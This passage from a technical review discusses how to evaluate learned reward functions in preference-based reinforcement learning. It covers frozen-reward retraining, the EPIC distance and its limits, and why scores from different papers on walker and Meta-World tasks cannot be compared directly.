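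To help isolate the reward's effect, Metcalf and colleagues trained a reward network in the usual loop, froze it, and used it to train a new policy from scratch. If the original agent did well only because reward and policy had developed together, the new one should do worse. Policies trained on REED's frozen rewards did better than those trained on PEBBLE's. For the quadruped, with more than 200 labels, REED's policies learned faster than policies trained on the target reward. For the walker, the new policies usually did slightly worse than the original ones, which suggests that the rewards fitted the original agent's experience too closely.

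They also measured how much the predicted reward for a given step changed from one update to the next. With few labels, REED's rewards were more stable than PEBBLE's, but with 500 or more labels the difference was small. So part of REED's benefit in the joint training loop may come from giving the policy a more stable reward to learn from. Verma and Metcalf report neither test for Hindsight PRIOR.

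### Measuring the reward itself

With a simulated teacher, researchers know the target reward and can compare it with the learned one step by step. Wang and colleagues did this for PRIMT, the method that edits clips with a language model, by plotting the two rewards and calculating R², which measures how closely one follows the other. Gao, Shi and colleagues made similar plots for a box-closing task. Comparing the rewards is the most direct check of credit assignment, but it can be too strict. If a learned reward moves credit from the pull to the grasp by potential shaping, R² falls even though the best policy stays the same.

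*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a measure that ignores such harmless differences, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward function to a standard form. In the notation of *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), this is

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big]$$

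Here s′ is the next state, and S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. The added averages cancel any potential shaping. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standard forms:

$$d(r_1, r_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(r_1),\,C(r_2)\big)}{2}}$$

The distance between two rewards runs from 0 for a perfect positive correlation to 1 for a perfect negative one. *STARC* (2023) explains that the distance is zero if the rewards differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number.

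*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when the reward depends only on the state a step reaches, one can simply use the correlation between the original rewards. Suppose the reward in the door example depends only on that state, and that approaching, grasping, pulling, idling and missing are equally common. The table compares the target with three other rewards that fit the first comparison equally well.

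| Reward | Loss on the first comparison | Correlation with target | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: 2 for the pull | 0.127 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 each for grasp and pull, −0.5 each for miss and idle | 0.127 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Rival: −1.5 for a miss, 0.5 for everything else | 0.127 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Grasp only: 2 for the grasp | 0.127 | −0.25 | 0.79 |

All four have the same comparison loss, but EPIC distinguishes them and needs no policy training. The 2020 paper proves that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return a policy optimal for one can lose under the other. In its experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the target predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in new environments.

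EPIC could measure how far the frozen rewards of PEBBLE, Hindsight PRIOR and the uniform version of Hindsight PRIOR are from the target reward. This would show whether importance weights bring the reward closer to the target or only speed up training. If Hindsight PRIOR had the smallest distance, the gains would come from a more accurate reward. If all three distances were similar, the more likely cause would be a steadier or more helpfully shaped reward.

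EPIC has limitations that matter for preference learning. Its result depends on the sampled states and actions, and a reward can be accurate in common states but wrong in the ones a new policy will visit. EPIC also samples S and S′ independently, so it evaluates the reward network on transitions that no robot could make. It ignores a constant added to every reward, although that constant can matter a great deal in tasks that end at the goal. It also ignores potential shaping, so a step-by-step comparison is still needed to tell whether a method has moved credit to a more helpful moment.

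### Comparing results across papers

Results from different papers can disagree even when the methods and tasks have the same names. On the walker task with 100 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.46 in the Hindsight PRIOR experiments and 0.34 in the REED experiments. Both sets of experiments used segments of 50 steps and new labels every 20,000 steps. The difference of 0.12 is nearly as large as Hindsight PRIOR's lead over PEBBLE on that task, so one can't rank methods by comparing scores from separate papers.

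Meta-World has the additional problem of two sets of rewards, which can distort rankings, as McLean and colleagues showed in 2025. MOORE, a method for learning ten tasks at once, had a published success rate of 89%, compared with 72% for soft modularisation, a simpler method. In their own runs, MOORE reached 61% with the old rewards and 83% with the new ones, behind soft modularisation's 71% and 85%. McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers state which version of the rewards they use and run the baselines themselves instead of copying published numbers.

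Their experiments involved no preference learning, but the advice applies here too. Verma and Metcalf's simulated teacher used the rewards packaged with Meta-World, but they did not specify the version. This makes the experiment harder to repeat or compare with later ones, though it need not affect the comparison between Hindsight PRIOR and its baselines if all of them used the same rewards. Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on a modified Meta-World, in which the goal and the robot's starting position vary at random and the state leaves out the previous time step. Their success rates therefore can't be compared with those reported for Hindsight PRIOR in 2024, even for tasks with the same name.

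No later work appears to have repeated Hindsight PRIOR's original experiments. The closest test, by Gao, Shi and colleagues in 2025, used the auxiliary loss with recorded data and weights from a demonstration, so it provides little evidence about the original results. Independent repetition can change results considerably, as it did for Preference Transformer in locomotion. The evidence for Hindsight PRIOR's lead on Meta-World is still five runs per task by the team that developed it.
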